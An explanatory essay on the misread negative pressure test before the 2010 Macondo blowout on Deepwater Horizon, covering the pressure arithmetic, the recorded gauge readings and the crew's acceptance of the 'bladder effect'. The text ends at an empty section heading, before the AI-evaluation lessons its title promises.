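# The misread negative pressure test on Deepwater Horizon, the Macondo well's cost pressure, and what they suggest about AI evaluations

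## The Macondo well and how a negative pressure test works

Macondo was an oil well that BP drilled in the Gulf of Mexico, about 50 miles off Louisiana, in water almost 5,000 feet deep. By 20 April 2010 the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had finished drilling the well and was sealing it so that the rig could leave. Late that afternoon it began a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well below that of the surrounding rock to see whether anything leaks in. A gauge that should have stayed at zero rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi). BP's two supervisors on the rig and the drilling crew discussed the reading at length, accepted an explanation for it, and at about 8 p.m. declared that the well had passed. The cement at the bottom was leaking. Oil and gas reached the rig less than two hours later, and eleven people died.

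### The companies and the people

BP held the lease on that stretch of seabed and 65 percent of the well, and two partners, Anadarko and MOEX, held the rest. BP's engineers in Houston designed the well and specified how to drill it, but BP did not own the rig and did little of the physical work. Transocean, the world's largest contractor of offshore rigs, supplied the Deepwater Horizon and its drilling crew. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement, and its subsidiary Sperry Drilling supplied people to monitor the well's instruments. Another contractor, M-I SWACO, managed the drilling fluids. Of the 126 people on board on 20 April, 79 worked for Transocean and seven for BP, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the inquiry that President Obama ordered, published it as a companion to its final report.

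Ten names recur in the record of the test.

| Person | Post | Place in the events of 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Kaluza | BP well site leader | On the day shift; present for the first attempts at the test |
| Donald Vidrine | BP well site leader | Took over from Kaluza that evening |
| Lee Lambert | BP trainee well site leader | Heard the discussion of the pressure reading |
| Jason Anderson | Transocean toolpusher | Came on for the night shift; died in the blowout |
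| Dewey Revette | Transocean driller | Operated the drilling controls; died in the blowout |
| John Guide | BP wells team leader, Houston | Supervised the well site leaders from shore |
| David Sims | BP wells operations manager | Guide's manager; on the rig for a visit |
| Mark Hafle | BP senior drilling engineer, Houston | Spoke to Vidrine by telephone after the test |
| Brian Morel | BP drilling engineer | Sent the rig its final procedure that morning |
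| Pat O'Bryan | BP vice president for drilling and completions in the Gulf | On the rig for the same visit as Sims |

A well site leader is BP's senior representative on a rig. Two of them work alternating twelve-hour shifts, and by industry practice the well site leader decides whether a test has passed. The toolpusher supervises the rig floor for the drilling contractor, and the driller works the machinery and watches the well. Transocean's people also had a say, because they ran such tests as part of their job and could stop work if they saw a danger. Kaluza was new to this crew. He was standing in for Ronnie Sepulvado, who had worked on the Deepwater Horizon since 2001 and had gone ashore for a training course.

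BP did not require its well site leaders to consult Houston before accepting a test. Nothing in the evidence shows that they asked Guide or Hafle for advice before accepting this one, or Sims and O'Bryan, two engineers who were on the rig during the test.

### Why the rig was leaving

The oil and gas at Macondo lay under high pressure in porous rock roughly 18,000 feet below sea level. While drilling, a crew holds such fluids back with drilling mud, a dense liquid that fills the well and the riser. The riser is the wide pipe that connects the rig to the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can close off the well. A well is overbalanced when the column of mud presses down harder than the fluids in the rock press in, which keeps them out. If the column becomes too light, the well is underbalanced, and only a physical seal keeps the oil and gas out. An unwanted flow into the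 well is called a kick, and an uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout.

Mud can also be so heavy that it cracks the rock and drains into it, as happened at Macondo on 9 April. The crew plugged the cracks, and BP stopped drilling at 18,360 feet, short of the planned 20,200, but it had found enough oil to make the well worth keeping. The crew lowered a last string of steel pipe, the production casing, to the bottom. Halliburton then pumped cement down through it, so that some would stay inside the lowest stretch of pipe and the rest would rise into the gap between pipe and rock. The pumping ended at 12:40 a.m. on 20 April. No one can see cement at that depth. The crew knew how much fluid had gone down, how much had come back and how hard the pumps had worked, but these measurements give little evidence of whether the cement has formed a seal.

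The next stage was temporary abandonment, which means sealing a finished well so that the rig can leave and another can come later. Drilling in deep water takes a large and costly rig, but a smaller one can install the equipment that collects the oil. Before the Deepwater Horizon could leave, its crew had to remove the riser and blowout preventer, which would also remove the mud in the riser.

BP's plan for 20 April was to lower the drill pipe, which runs from the rig down into the well, to 8,367 feet below sea level (3,300 feet below the seabed). The crew would then replace the mud between that depth and the blowout preventer with seawater and run the negative pressure test. After the test, they would also replace the mud in the riser with seawater, and only then set a second cement plug at 8,367 feet.

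BP planned to remove the mud before setting the second plug, partly because the last job was to fit a lockdown sleeve, a device that fastens the casing to the top of the well. BP left the sleeve until last so that no other work could damage it. Fitting it took 100,000 pounds of force, which the engineers planned to get by hanging about 3,000 feet of drill pipe below the sleeve, so the plug had to sit deeper than the end of that pipe. They also believed that cement sets better in seawater than in mud, so the mud had to come out first. Federal rules called for such plugs to be within 1,000 feet of the seabed, but the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, approved BP's deeper one in less than 90 minutes.

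The chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill thought most of this unnecessary, because BP had used heavier, shorter pipe and a shallower plug to fit sleeves at other wells, cement can set in mud, and an extra plug lower down would have given the well a second seal. BP disputed the finding and maintained that the well's circumstances called for its procedure. Either way, once seawater replaced the mud, the cement at the bottom would be the only barrier in place in the well. The blowout preventer could serve as a backup only if somebody noticed a kick and closed it in time, and its rams take 40 seconds to a minute to shut.

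### The weight of a column of fluid

How much the mud was doing is a matter of simple arithmetic. The pressure that a standing column of fluid exerts at its foot, its hydrostatic pressure, depends on how tall the column is and how dense the fluid is:

depth in feet × density in pounds per gallon × 0.052 = pressure in psi

The 0.052 only converts units. A column one foot tall on a base of one square inch holds 12 cubic inches, a US gallon holds 231, and 12 divided by 231 is 0.052. So 1,000 feet of seawater, at 8.6 pounds per gallon, exerts about 447 psi, and 1,000 feet of mud at 14.0 pounds per gallon exerts 728. The pipe's width does not affect the pressure, so a three-inch pipe and a twenty-inch pipe give the same reading if the same fluid stands equally high in both.

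The relevant depth at Macondo is 8,367 feet, because the mud below that point was to stay in place. A column of mud that deep exerts 8,367 × 14.0 × 0.052, or about 6,090 psi, and seawater exerts about 3,740. Replacing the mud with seawater would therefore reduce the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 2,350 psi. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the final report by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, gives the same figure for the drop, as does Morel's note to the rig. The chapter also puts the mud at roughly 14.5 pounds per gallon in one place, which would make the drop nearly 2,570 psi, so the engineers were evidently working with 14.0 pounds per gallon. Without those 2,350 psi, the fluids in the rock would press harder than the column above them.

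The same arithmetic explains how a gauge on the rig can reveal a leak three miles down. In an invented example, the fluid in the rock is at 5,000 psi and the column of fluid in the well presses down with 4,000 psi. If the cement leaks and the crew has shut the valve at the top, the column cannot flow out, and the gauge at the top rises to the difference, 1,000 psi. If the cement holds, the rock's pressure never reaches the column and the gauge stays at zero.

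### Three tests in one day

The crew ran three kinds of pressure test on 20 April, each on a different part of the well.

The seal assembly test came first, in the early hours. It checks the joint at the seabed from which the casing hangs. The crew blocks the casing just below the joint, closes the blowout preventer around the drill pipe above it, pumps fluid into the small space between them and watches whether the pressure holds. The pressure held both times they ran the test. The test did not check the bottom cement, which was below the block, some 13,000 feet further down.

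The crew ran the positive pressure test around midday. It works like pumping up a tyre to look for a puncture. With the drill pipe out of the way, they shut the blowout preventer completely and pumped fluid into the well beneath it, to 250 psi for five minutes and then to a much higher pressure for half an hour. That higher pressure was 2,500 psi according to the Commission's chapter and 2,700 psi according to its chief counsel, but both say it held. Kaluza showed O'Bryan the chart that afternoon, and O'Bryan said, "Things looked good with the positive test."

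They did look good, but the test did not check the bottom cement, so a well with useless cement there could pass. When a crew pumps cement down a casing, it sends a plug down behind the cement to separate it from the mud that follows. The plug comes to rest on top of the cement inside the pipe and blocks it off, so the added pressure never reached the cement. The test also pushes outward, from the well towards the rock, while the danger at Macondo was pressure pushing inward from the rock.

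Technicians from the oilfield company Schlumberger had been waiting on the rig to run a separate check of the cement with acoustic instruments, but BP sent them home that morning because the cement job seemed to have gone well. These instruments can find gaps in the cement around the outside of a casing, but not in the cement inside its lowest section, through which the chief counsel's team thought the oil and gas had most likely entered.

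That left the negative pressure test, the only one of the three that could show whether the bottom cement would hold. The test puts the well in the condition it will be in after it is abandoned, while the crew can still reverse the change. The crew pumps spacer, a fluid that keeps seawater and mud apart, down the drill pipe, followed by seawater. Both come out at the lower end of the pipe and push the mud up past the blowout preventer into the riser. The crew then closes the annular preventer, a rubber ring in the blowout preventer that squeezes shut around the drill pipe. The ring now supports the heavy fluid in the riser, so that fluid no longer presses on the well. Next the crew bleeds off the pressure by opening a valve at the top of the drill pipe and letting fluid out until the pressure falls to zero. With 2,350 psi less pressure at the bottom of the well, the cement has to hold back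 the reservoir by itself, and the crew watches to see whether it does. If it does not, they can put the mud back and repair the cement, a job that could take many days.

### What a pass looks like

A well passes if, for a sustained period, nothing flows out while the line to the rig is open and no pressure builds up once the line is shut. Some pressure at first is normal, because pumping leaves a little trapped in the pipe. Liquids hardly compress, so bleeding off that pressure should release only a small volume of fluid, and the gauge should then stay at zero. If the pressure comes back, it has a source other than the pumping.

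The condition applies to every line open to the well. Besides the drill pipe, the Deepwater Horizon had a kill line, a pipe about three inches wide that ran from the rig to the blowout preventer. With the annular preventer closed and the valves open, both led into the same enclosed space. The National Commission's chief counsel compared them to two straws in one glass of water. If both lines are unobstructed and hold the same liquid to the same height, their gauges must show the same pressure, and bleeding one line lowers the pressure in the other.

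Pressure on one line and none on the other therefore cannot be a pass. The disagreement means that a valve is shut, or that one of the lines is clogged or has a heavier fluid in it. A blocked line shows no flow and no pressure whether the well is sound or leaking, so a zero reading is weak evidence until the crew has confirmed that the line is clear. Pressure that returns after repeated bleeding is stronger evidence, because it must have a source.

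The US Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) found that neither BP nor Transocean had given the crew a test procedure that said what would count as success or what to do if the readings looked odd. The instructions in Morel's note were one sentence long. Federal rules did not yet require a negative pressure test, the industry had no standard way of doing one, and an independent expert admitted looking in an academic text for a description. Still, the chief counsel's team did not think the test was too hard for a drilling crew. It consists of deliberately underbalancing a well and watching for a kick, and Transocean expected its crews to recognise kicks during ordinary drilling, which is much busier.

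### The blowout

Nine Transocean employees, including Anderson and Revette, and two M-I SWACO engineers died. The usual count of the injured is seventeen, but the Chemical Safety Board (2016) called that number "somewhat ambiguous" because others sought treatment in the following weeks and Transocean reported 63 injury claims still pending in December 2014. The rig sank on 22 April. Oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days, and estimates of the total range from about 3.2 million to 5 million barrels.

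## What the pressure gauges recorded

Sperry Drilling's system sent pressures, pump strokes and tank levels from the rig to shore until the first explosion, so a record of the negative pressure test survives. The investigators who used it differ only slightly on the pressures. The chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill put the lowest reading in the first attempt at 260 psi, while BP's internal *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) puts it at 273 psi.

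The amounts of fluid that came out of the well are much less certain. From about 4 p.m. to 5:50 p.m. the crew was cleaning the trip tank, a small tank used to measure such flows, and BP's investigators considered the flow data from that period unreliable. Most of the volume figures therefore come from witnesses, who disagree.

### The readings in order

Shortly after 3 p.m. the driller, Dewey Revette, pumped seawater into the kill line and two similar pipes. This left about 1,200 psi in the kill line, which nobody bled off. Just before 4 p.m. the crew began pumping about 424 barrels (42 gallons each) of spacer down the drill pipe, followed by 30 barrels of fresh water and 352 of seawater. The spacer weighed 16 pounds per gallon, more than the mud and nearly twice as much as the seawater. All of the spacer should have ended up in the riser, above the blowout preventer. The crew stopped the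 pumps at about 4:53 p.m. and closed the annular preventer.

The table compares the readings that followed with those to expect from a sound well and a correctly prepared test. Times are approximate.

| Time | Action | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:54 p.m. | Crew stops the pumps and closes the annular preventer | Drill pipe at about 1,600 psi | 2,325 psi |
| 4:55 to 4:57 | Crew bleeds the drill pipe to 1,250 psi to match the kill line, then connects the two | Both steady at 1,250 psi | Drill pipe rises to 1,400 psi; kill line falls to 645 |
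| 4:58 | Crew bleeds the drill pipe | Falls to zero and stays there | Stops at 260 psi; rebuilds to 1,262 |
| 5:26 | Crew bleeds the drill pipe again, after tightening the annular preventer | Zero, with 3 to 5 barrels returned | Zero, with about 15 barrels returned; rebuilds to 773 psi |
| 5:53 | Crew bleeds the well through the kill line | Zero on both lines, little fluid | Drill pipe falls almost to zero, with 3 to 15 barrels returned; rises to 1,400 psi by 6:35 |
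| 7:15 to 7:45 | Crew watches the open kill line | No flow, and zero on both lines | No flow and zero on the kill line; 1,400 psi on the drill pipe |

Three witnesses remembered 23 to 25 barrels coming out in the first round of bleeding, although two of them placed it in the step down to 1,250 psi. Either way, it was far too much. In the positive pressure test at midday, about 6.5 barrels had raised the pressure in the well from zero to 2,500 psi. Several times that volume had now come out, and the pipe still held pressure.

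At about 5:10 p.m. the crew noticed that the fluid in the riser had dropped. One man later described people shining a flashlight down to see how far. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's manager on the rig, told them to tighten the annular preventer. They raised its closing pressure from 1,500 to 1,900 psi and refilled the riser with 20 to 60 barrels of mud, depending on the account. After that the riser stayed full. A leak past the preventer's rubber ring was a reasonable explanation for the readings so far, because heavy fluid running down from the riser would have kept the pressure in the well up.

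The next bleed tested the cement better because the crew had closed the other way in. The drill pipe pressure reached zero this time, but the pipe released about 15 barrels of fluid before it did. BP's investigators calculated that a sealed well would have released about 3.5, and they concluded that oil and gas first entered the well during this bleed. When the crew then opened a valve they had shut between the well and the pressure sensor, the reading climbed to 773 psi in less than a minute, so pressure had probably been building behind the valve. It would most likely have gone higher if they had not started bleeding again.

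Shortly before 6 p.m. the crew bled the well through the kill line. At least one witness said Bob Kaluza had told them to. The drill pipe pressure fell during the bleed, which suggests that the two lines were connected at that point. A witness saw the kill line spurting, and it was still flowing when the crew shut it. Over the next 35 minutes, with the lines shut, the drill pipe pressure climbed to 1,400 psi and levelled off.

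That figure is close to what the rock would produce. Engineering Services, a firm that simulated the well for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014), calculated that the seawater and mud in the well exerted about 10,950 psi at the bottom, while the fluids in the rock were at about 11,990 psi. A leak would therefore show as about 1,040 psi on the rig if the well still held only seawater and mud. Oil that had already entered the well would have raised the reading, because oil is lighter than mud. According to the National Commission's chief counsel, later analysis puts the expected reading at about 1,400 psi for a well with no cement at the bottom.

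After a discussion, the crew moved to the kill line for what they regarded as a second test. (John Smith, an expert witness who reviewed the rig's data, counted four tests that afternoon, but the crew recognised only two.) They pumped in a little seawater to make sure the line was full, then opened it, and about 0.6 barrels came out. They shut it, the pressure rose slowly to 30 psi, and they let out another 0.2 barrels. From about 7:15 p.m. they watched the open line for half an hour and saw no flow. The drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi throughout. At 7:55 p.m. they concluded that the well had passed.

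When the crew reopened the annular preventer at 8 p.m., the weight of the heavy fluid in the riser pressed on the well again and stopped the oil from coming in. Simulations by BP's team and by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's consultant both show the flow starting again at about 8:50 p.m., once seawater had replaced enough of that fluid. The fluid, rather than the cement, therefore kept the well quiet for most of an hour after the test.

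### Why the drill pipe should have read about 1,600 psi

The drill pipe and the space around it form a U-tube, two columns of fluid that join at the bottom. If one column is heavier, it pushes up on the other, and a closed valve at the top of the lighter column traps the difference as pressure. At Macondo the drill pipe held seawater, and the space around it held mud and spacer in the riser with seawater below. The seawater below the blowout preventer should have been the same on both sides and so cancelled out, which leaves only the top 5,001 feet to compare. Investigators give the sum in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016):

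- Mud in the riser: 3,746 feet × 14.2 pounds per gallon × 0.052 = 2,766 psi
- Spacer in the riser: 1,255 feet × 16 × 0.052 = 1,044 psi
- Seawater in the drill pipe: 5,001 feet × 8.55 × 0.052 = 2,223 psi
- Expected pressure: 2,766 + 1,044 − 2,223 = 1,587 psi

Smith's own figure was 1,610 psi. The gauge read 2,325 psi, about 740 psi higher than the sum gives. The most likely reason is that some of the spacer was still below the blowout preventer.

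A small volume of misplaced spacer can raise the drill pipe reading by hundreds of psi because the well is much narrower than the riser. One barrel of spacer fills about three feet of the riser but more than twenty feet of the gap between the drill pipe and the casing. Each 1,000 feet of spacer where seawater should have been adds 1,000 × (16 − 8.55) × 0.052, or about 387 psi, to the reading. An excess of 740 psi would take about 1,900 feet of spacer.

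The second odd reading gives nearly the same answer. The kill line enters the well at the blowout preventer, above the misplaced spacer, and the drill pipe opens 3,300 feet further down, below the spacer. With the two lines connected, the extra weight of the spacer between their openings should have made the drill pipe pressure higher. The observed difference was 1,400 − 645, or 755 psi, which corresponds to about 1,950 feet of spacer.

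Both readings came before the crew first tried to bleed the drill pipe pressure to zero. Anyone who had the figure of 1,600 psi could have seen that the test was not set up as planned. The remedy was simple but slow. The crew could have opened the annular preventer, pumped more seawater until all the spacer was in the riser, and started the test again.

### Where the spacer went

All the inquiries agree that spacer was below the blowout preventer during the test, but they disagree about how much and how it got there. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's consultant calculated 65 barrels, while Transocean's figure was 100. The consultant calculated that the spacer reached between 1,500 and 2,000 feet down, and Smith estimated that it reached at least 1,830 feet below the seabed. The consultant adjusted the simulation until it matched the recorded pressures, so the match is not independent evidence.

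BP's investigators calculated that the pumping had put the bottom of the spacer 12 feet above the blowout preventer, and that about 50 barrels then leaked back past the annular preventer. That margin is thin, and the calculation assumes that none of the heavy spacer sank through the lighter seawater pushing it up. The timing is a bigger difficulty, because by BP's own chronology the drill pipe was already at 2,325 psi when the pumps stopped, before any fluid could have leaked past a closed annular preventer. The leak therefore cannot have started the problem, though it may well have added to it.

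A better candidate is that the pump was less efficient than the crew assumed. The crew counted pump strokes rather than measuring the seawater directly as it went down the well, and M-I SWACO's written procedure assumed 0.126 barrels per stroke. That is 96.1 percent of the pump's theoretical output, the usual assumption on the Deepwater Horizon. A later analysis of the data, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board adopted, estimated the actual figure at 89 to 91 percent. The driller counted about 805 barrels of spacer and water, so at 90 percent he would have pumped about 50 barrels less than he thought.

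When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's consultant assumed a pump efficiency low enough to explain the flow coming back to the rig, the simulated pressures were wrong. The consultant got a better match by assuming that fluid was also escaping low in the well, through the casing or past the rubber plug above the cement. On this theory, the riser level fell in the roughly two minutes between stopping the pumps and closing the annular preventer, which may never have leaked. The drill pipe pressure did begin to drop just after the crew closed the preventer, which fits a leak somewhere.

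There are several objections to the theory. The casing and the plug had held pressure at midday, and the consultant found no physical evidence or technical reason for either to have failed afterward. The simulated loss from the riser is 5 to 15 barrels, which is less than the volume of mud used to refill the riser in any account. The National Commission's chief counsel had already rejected an earlier version of the theory, partly because it required the well to lose fluid and take it in at the same time. Looking down the riser before closing the annular preventer would have settled the question, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

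### The zero on the kill line

At the end of the test, nothing was flowing from the open top of the kill line, while the drill pipe held 1,400 psi. Part of the difference was probably due to the weight of the misplaced spacer, which would have lowered the pressure on the kill line without blocking it, but how large a part is unclear. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's consultant calculated that the kill line should still have shown about 800 psi. Smith thought an obstruction would have needed to hold back only 100 to 200 psi. The National Commission's chief counsel wrote that a clear kill line would have shown the full 1,400 psi, which could be right only if the fluid on both sides had been the same. On all three accounts, something besides weight was keeping the kill line at zero, and investigators have proposed four explanations.

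The most widely favoured explanation is that the spacer itself blocked the kill line. BP had made the spacer from leftover material meant to plug cracks in rock, and M-I SWACO had warned that it could set in "small restrictions" in the tools on the drill pipe. When the crew bled the well through the narrow kill line at 5:53 p.m., the flow could have drawn spacer up into the line, about 600 feet in the consultant's simulation. The spacer could have jammed there, or set like a gel while it stood still. This would explain why the line was spurting before 6 p.m. but not flowing an hour later. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody recovered a plug.

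BP's team suggested that someone had accidentally closed a valve between the kill line and the blowout preventer. That valve had been open during the previous bleed, so the crew would have had to close it and almost immediately forget doing so. Transocean suggested that mud remained in the kill line because the crew had never fully flushed it. Smith answered that the volumes pumped that afternoon, and the pressures afterwards, indicated a line full of seawater. John Guide and Brian Morel of BP proposed hydrates, ice-like solids that form when gas meets cold water under pressure. There is no evidence that gas had risen as far as the blowout preventer by then.

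No one knows why the gauges disagreed, and probably no one ever will. The crew may have been able to find out at the time which gauge to trust. The blowout preventer had two pressure sensors that the driller could read from the rig, and the crew had used them while controlling a kick the month before. If the sensors were working, they should have shown a pressure consistent with the drill pipe's. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board could not establish whether they were working that day, and there is no evidence that anyone checked them. Neither company's well control manual mentioned using them.

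### Was the result ambiguous?

The National Commission's chief counsel concluded that the readings "were not ambiguous" and cited an expert who called the rise to 1,400 psi a "conclusive failure". BP's investigators wrote more mildly of "a failed or inconclusive test". The difference hardly mattered for the decision that evening, because only a pass could justify removing the mud.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected to inquiries that called that evening's warning signs obvious. It argued that investigators had long modelling and hindsight, and the crew had neither. This is right for some of the readings. A pressure of 2,325 psi or a volume of 15 barrels means little to someone who does not know that the expected values are 1,600 psi and about 3.5 barrels, and there is no evidence that anybody present had worked out either number. The first failed bleed also had an innocent explanation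 in the annular preventer, which the crew found and dealt with. At 5:15 p.m., even an expert with all the right numbers could have been unsure whether the cement was leaking, but would have known that the test needed to start again.

An expert might also have discounted the disagreement between the two gauges. Enough misplaced spacer could produce a large pressure difference between the lines even in a sound well, so the readings of zero and 1,400 psi show that something was wrong but don't identify the cause.

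Stationary spacer fluid cannot restore pressure in the drill pipe after the crew has bled it off and shut the valves. By 6:35 p.m. the pressure had returned after three separate bleeds, the last two with the annular preventer sealed, and had settled near the pressure that the rock would supply. The National Commission's chief counsel held that once the annular preventer was sealed, only failed cement could explain the pressure. Recognising this requires only the rule that pressure which keeps returning has a source, not a model or a forecast of the right pressure.

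The missing calculations therefore explain only part of the mistake. Without them, the early readings were unclear to the people on the rig, though an expert would have understood them, and the crew missed the chance to notice the misplaced spacer and restart. But the missing calculations do not explain why the men on the rig accepted 1,400 psi on the drill pipe. They noticed that reading and discussed it before accepting that a "bladder effect" had caused it.

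The pressure data cannot show what the men on the rig were thinking. The data would look the same whether the crew never looked at the 2,325 psi reading or saw it and thought it normal. The gauges recorded pressure falling as the crew opened the kill line at 5:53 p.m., but not whether Kaluza wanted to follow the drilling permit, which called for a test on that line, or had begun to doubt the drill pipe readings.

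## What the survivors said, and the bladder effect

Most of what we know about the discussion of the 1,400 psi reading comes from three BP employees, Bob Kaluza, Donald Vidrine and the trainee Lee Lambert. Jason Anderson, Dewey Revette and the assistant driller Steve Curtis took part in it for Transocean, and all three died that night. Kaluza and Vidrine would not talk to investigators from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, one citing his health and the other his constitutional right to remain silent. The investigators relied instead on notes BP's own team took when it interviewed the two men about a week after the blowout. Lambert testified in public that July.

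Transocean disputes these accounts, in which the mistake originated with its dead toolpusher. The National Commission's chief counsel found them consistent with one another and found no testimony or document that contradicted them. Their consistency is weaker evidence because all three men worked for BP, and Kaluza had discussed the explanation with colleagues within days. But Kaluza and Lambert both admitted accepting an explanation that experts reject, which makes it less likely that they invented the story as an excuse.

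Several witnesses said Randy Ezell, Transocean's senior toolpusher, was in the discussion, but Ezell testified that he left before the pressure reached 1,400 psi and that nobody asked him about it. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, it is disputed whether everyone present accepted the explanation.

### In the drill shack

The crew had been puzzled for some time before the 1,400 psi reading. When a party of visiting executives came through the drill shack, the driller's cabin on the rig floor, Transocean's Daun Winslow saw that the men were confused. He asked Ezell and Jimmy Harrell, the rig's manager, to stay and help. Chris Pleasant, a Transocean engineer, later testified that Anderson was sure no mud had leaked through the annular preventer, and that the group never clearly understood where the missing fluid had gone. The men also seem to have noticed the earlier mismatch between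 the drill pipe and kill line readings and attributed it to heavy mud left in the kill line. They were probably right that a difference in fluid weight was the cause, but the heavy fluid was spacer, and it was in the well.

Kaluza probably missed the start of the test. He had been in his office doing calculations for the second cement plug, and by his own account he reached the rig floor while the crew was refilling the riser. Shortly before 6 p.m. he reportedly said, "Let's open the kill line and see what happens," and then left to talk to Vidrine, who was about to relieve him. When the two came back together, the drill pipe pressure was at or approaching 1,400 psi. The toolpushers also changed shift at 6 p.m. Revette, whose shift ran from noon to midnight, was probably the only leading participant who had seen the whole sequence of readings.

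According to the BP witnesses, Anderson told them that the pressure came from a "bladder effect", which he also called "annular compressibility". He said, "Bob and Don, this happens all the time." Revette agreed that he had seen it before. Lambert asked about it and accepted Anderson's answer, but later testified that on reflection it did not make sense.

It was natural to believe Anderson. He had spent most of a decade on the rig, and a Transocean appraisal from October 2009, quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, praised him for making "quality decisions on a consistent basis". He and Murry Sepulvado, one of BP's other well site leaders, had devised the method that the crew used for negative pressure tests at two earlier wells. Ezell recalled that Anderson had a form listing expected drill pipe pressures, but no account of the test mentions anyone looking at it. His knowledge came from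 experience, because Transocean did not teach its crews to run or interpret these tests, and he had no more formal training in them than the BP men did.

Kaluza had worked mainly onshore and had never run or watched a negative pressure test, according to Bud's Offshore Energy, a website sympathetic to both well site leaders. In BP's interview notes, he reasoned that if Anderson had seen the effect so many times, "it must be true".

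Vidrine was harder to satisfy. He told BP's interviewers that he kept talking about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it "humorous", and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board says the crew teased him. He also insisted on a new test, this time on the kill line, because he said BP's permit called for a test there. The chief counsel doubted that this was the whole reason, because BP had already departed from the permit in other ways, and Ezell testified that Vidrine "wasn't happy with the results from the first test."

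Vidrine gave a different account in February 2016, when he testified at Kaluza's trial on a water pollution charge. Vidrine had already pleaded guilty to the same charge. AP's *Ex-BP supervisor testifies colleague didn't pass on info* reported his testimony that Kaluza had told him the first test was a success because the crew got the pressure to zero, although they had bled off 65 barrels, which was not typical. Vidrine said he ran the second test because an onshore engineer had specified it. He also said Kaluza never told him that the drill pipe pressure had failed to stay at zero for 30 minutes, or that he was worried the test had failed. Asked whether knowing that the first test was bad might have changed his decision, Vidrine answered, "Yeah, it might have."

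Poor handover between shifts may well have mattered, because the strongest evidence of a leak was that the pressure kept coming back, and Vidrine was absent for most of that time. But it cannot explain much of his decision. If Kaluza told him that the crew had bled the pressure to zero, and Vidrine then saw 1,400 psi on the gauge, he knew the pressure had come back at least once. The 2010 notes, in which Vidrine keeps returning to that reading, are also closer to the event than the testimony he gave six years later as a prosecution witness.

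The discussion continued during the kill line test. When nothing had flowed from that line for half an hour, Vidrine judged the test a success and nobody disagreed. The chief counsel thinks the men decided as a group. The Transocean crew argued for a pass, the well site leaders came to agree, and the wish for agreement probably made it less clear who was responsible. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board estimates that the men discussed the readings for 80 minutes. It found no sign in the survivors' testimony that anyone suggested the well might be leaking, though with so few survivors, someone may have suggested it and been forgotten.

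Vidrine gave BP's interviewers a further reason, unrelated to the bladder effect. He had been watching for changes in the pressure rather than its level, and since it held steady at 1,400 psi, he concluded that no gas was coming up the well. He was mistaken, because the pressure from a leak also levels off once the pressure in the well matches the pressure in the rock. Vidrine, Kaluza and the engineer Brian Morel all described a successful test only in terms of whether the well flowed, without reference to pressure.

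In 2016 Vidrine also testified that he recalled taking part in about 50 earlier negative pressure tests and that none, to his knowledge, had failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists this among the reasons the men expected the test to pass. That was a fair expectation before the test began, but it also meant that Vidrine could not recognise a failure from experience. And if pressure of this kind really appeared "all the time", he should have seen it often in 50 tests. Nothing in the accounts suggests that he had, and his long questioning suggests that it was new to him.

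### The explanation and its faults

Lambert recalled Anderson saying that the heavy mud in the riser pushed down on the closed annular preventer, which passed the pressure into the well and up the drill pipe. In this explanation, the preventer's rubber ring would act like the skin of a bladder full of water: pressing on the outside raises the pressure inside, although nothing gets through.

Kaluza still believed this after the blowout. Less than a week later he explained the theory in an email to John Guide and another colleague, and he was still describing the test results as "rock solid". He wrote that fluid in the riser pressed on the preventer with 1,400 to 1,500 psi more than the fluid below it, so pressure could build up under the ring even though the ring stopped any flow. He also suggested how the well could have passed the test and then blown out. By his account, replacing the mud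 with seawater should have lowered the pressure in the well by 2,350 psi, but the bladder effect had added back 1,400 to 1,500 psi. The pressure therefore fell by only 850 to 950 psi during the test, and the full reduction came only when the crew removed the mud from the riser.

When the email reached Pat O'Bryan, BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf, he replied with several lines of question marks. Every industry expert the chief counsel's team consulted said that the bladder effect does not exist. The Justice Department said the same when it charged Kaluza and Vidrine with manslaughter, as Energy News Bulletin's *Bladder effect was nonsense* reported.

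The chief counsel called the theory implausible on its face, which is a little harsh, because a flexible skin does pass on pressure. The reading was also about the right size, since the fluid in the riser exerted almost 1,600 psi more than an equal height of seawater. The crew would have seen a similar reading whenever they tested on the drill pipe with heavy fluid in the riser. This pressure appears when the preventer closes and goes away when the crew bleeds it off. Anderson and Revette can't confirm it, but one guess is that they were remembering this ordinary pressure, or earlier leaks past the preventer, which Murry Sepulvado described as common.

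But the pressure came back after the crew bled the lines. John Smith, the expert witness, pointed out that bleeding them would have removed any pressure caused by a bladder effect. A rough calculation shows why. At midday it had taken about 6.5 barrels of fluid to raise the pressure in the well by 2,500 psi, so raising it by 1,400 psi would take about 3.6 barrels. To restore the pressure after a bleed, the rubber ring would have had to push that much fluid down into the well. The opening it closes is 18¾ inches across, so the rubber would have had to bulge downward by more than ten feet. Fluid leaking past the ring could also have restored the pressure, but the riser stayed full after the crew tightened the preventer.

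The theory also doesn't explain why the second bleed released 11 or 12 barrels more fluid than a sealed well would have, because a rubber ring that lets nothing through cannot supply the excess.

The bladder effect did not explain the kill line result that reassured everybody. Pressure passing through the ring should have pushed fluid up both lines, yet the kill line read zero while the drill pipe read 1,400 psi. If something else was holding the kill line at zero, that reading was no evidence that the cement was sound.

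Even someone who firmly believed in the bladder effect should have refused to pass the test. By the arithmetic in Kaluza's email, the cement had faced a pressure reduction of at most 950 psi, about 40 percent of what it would face once the crew removed the mud from the riser. If Anderson was right, the crew had not yet created the conditions the test was meant to imitate. There is no sign that anybody worked this out on the evening of 20 April.

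### Checks that would have settled it

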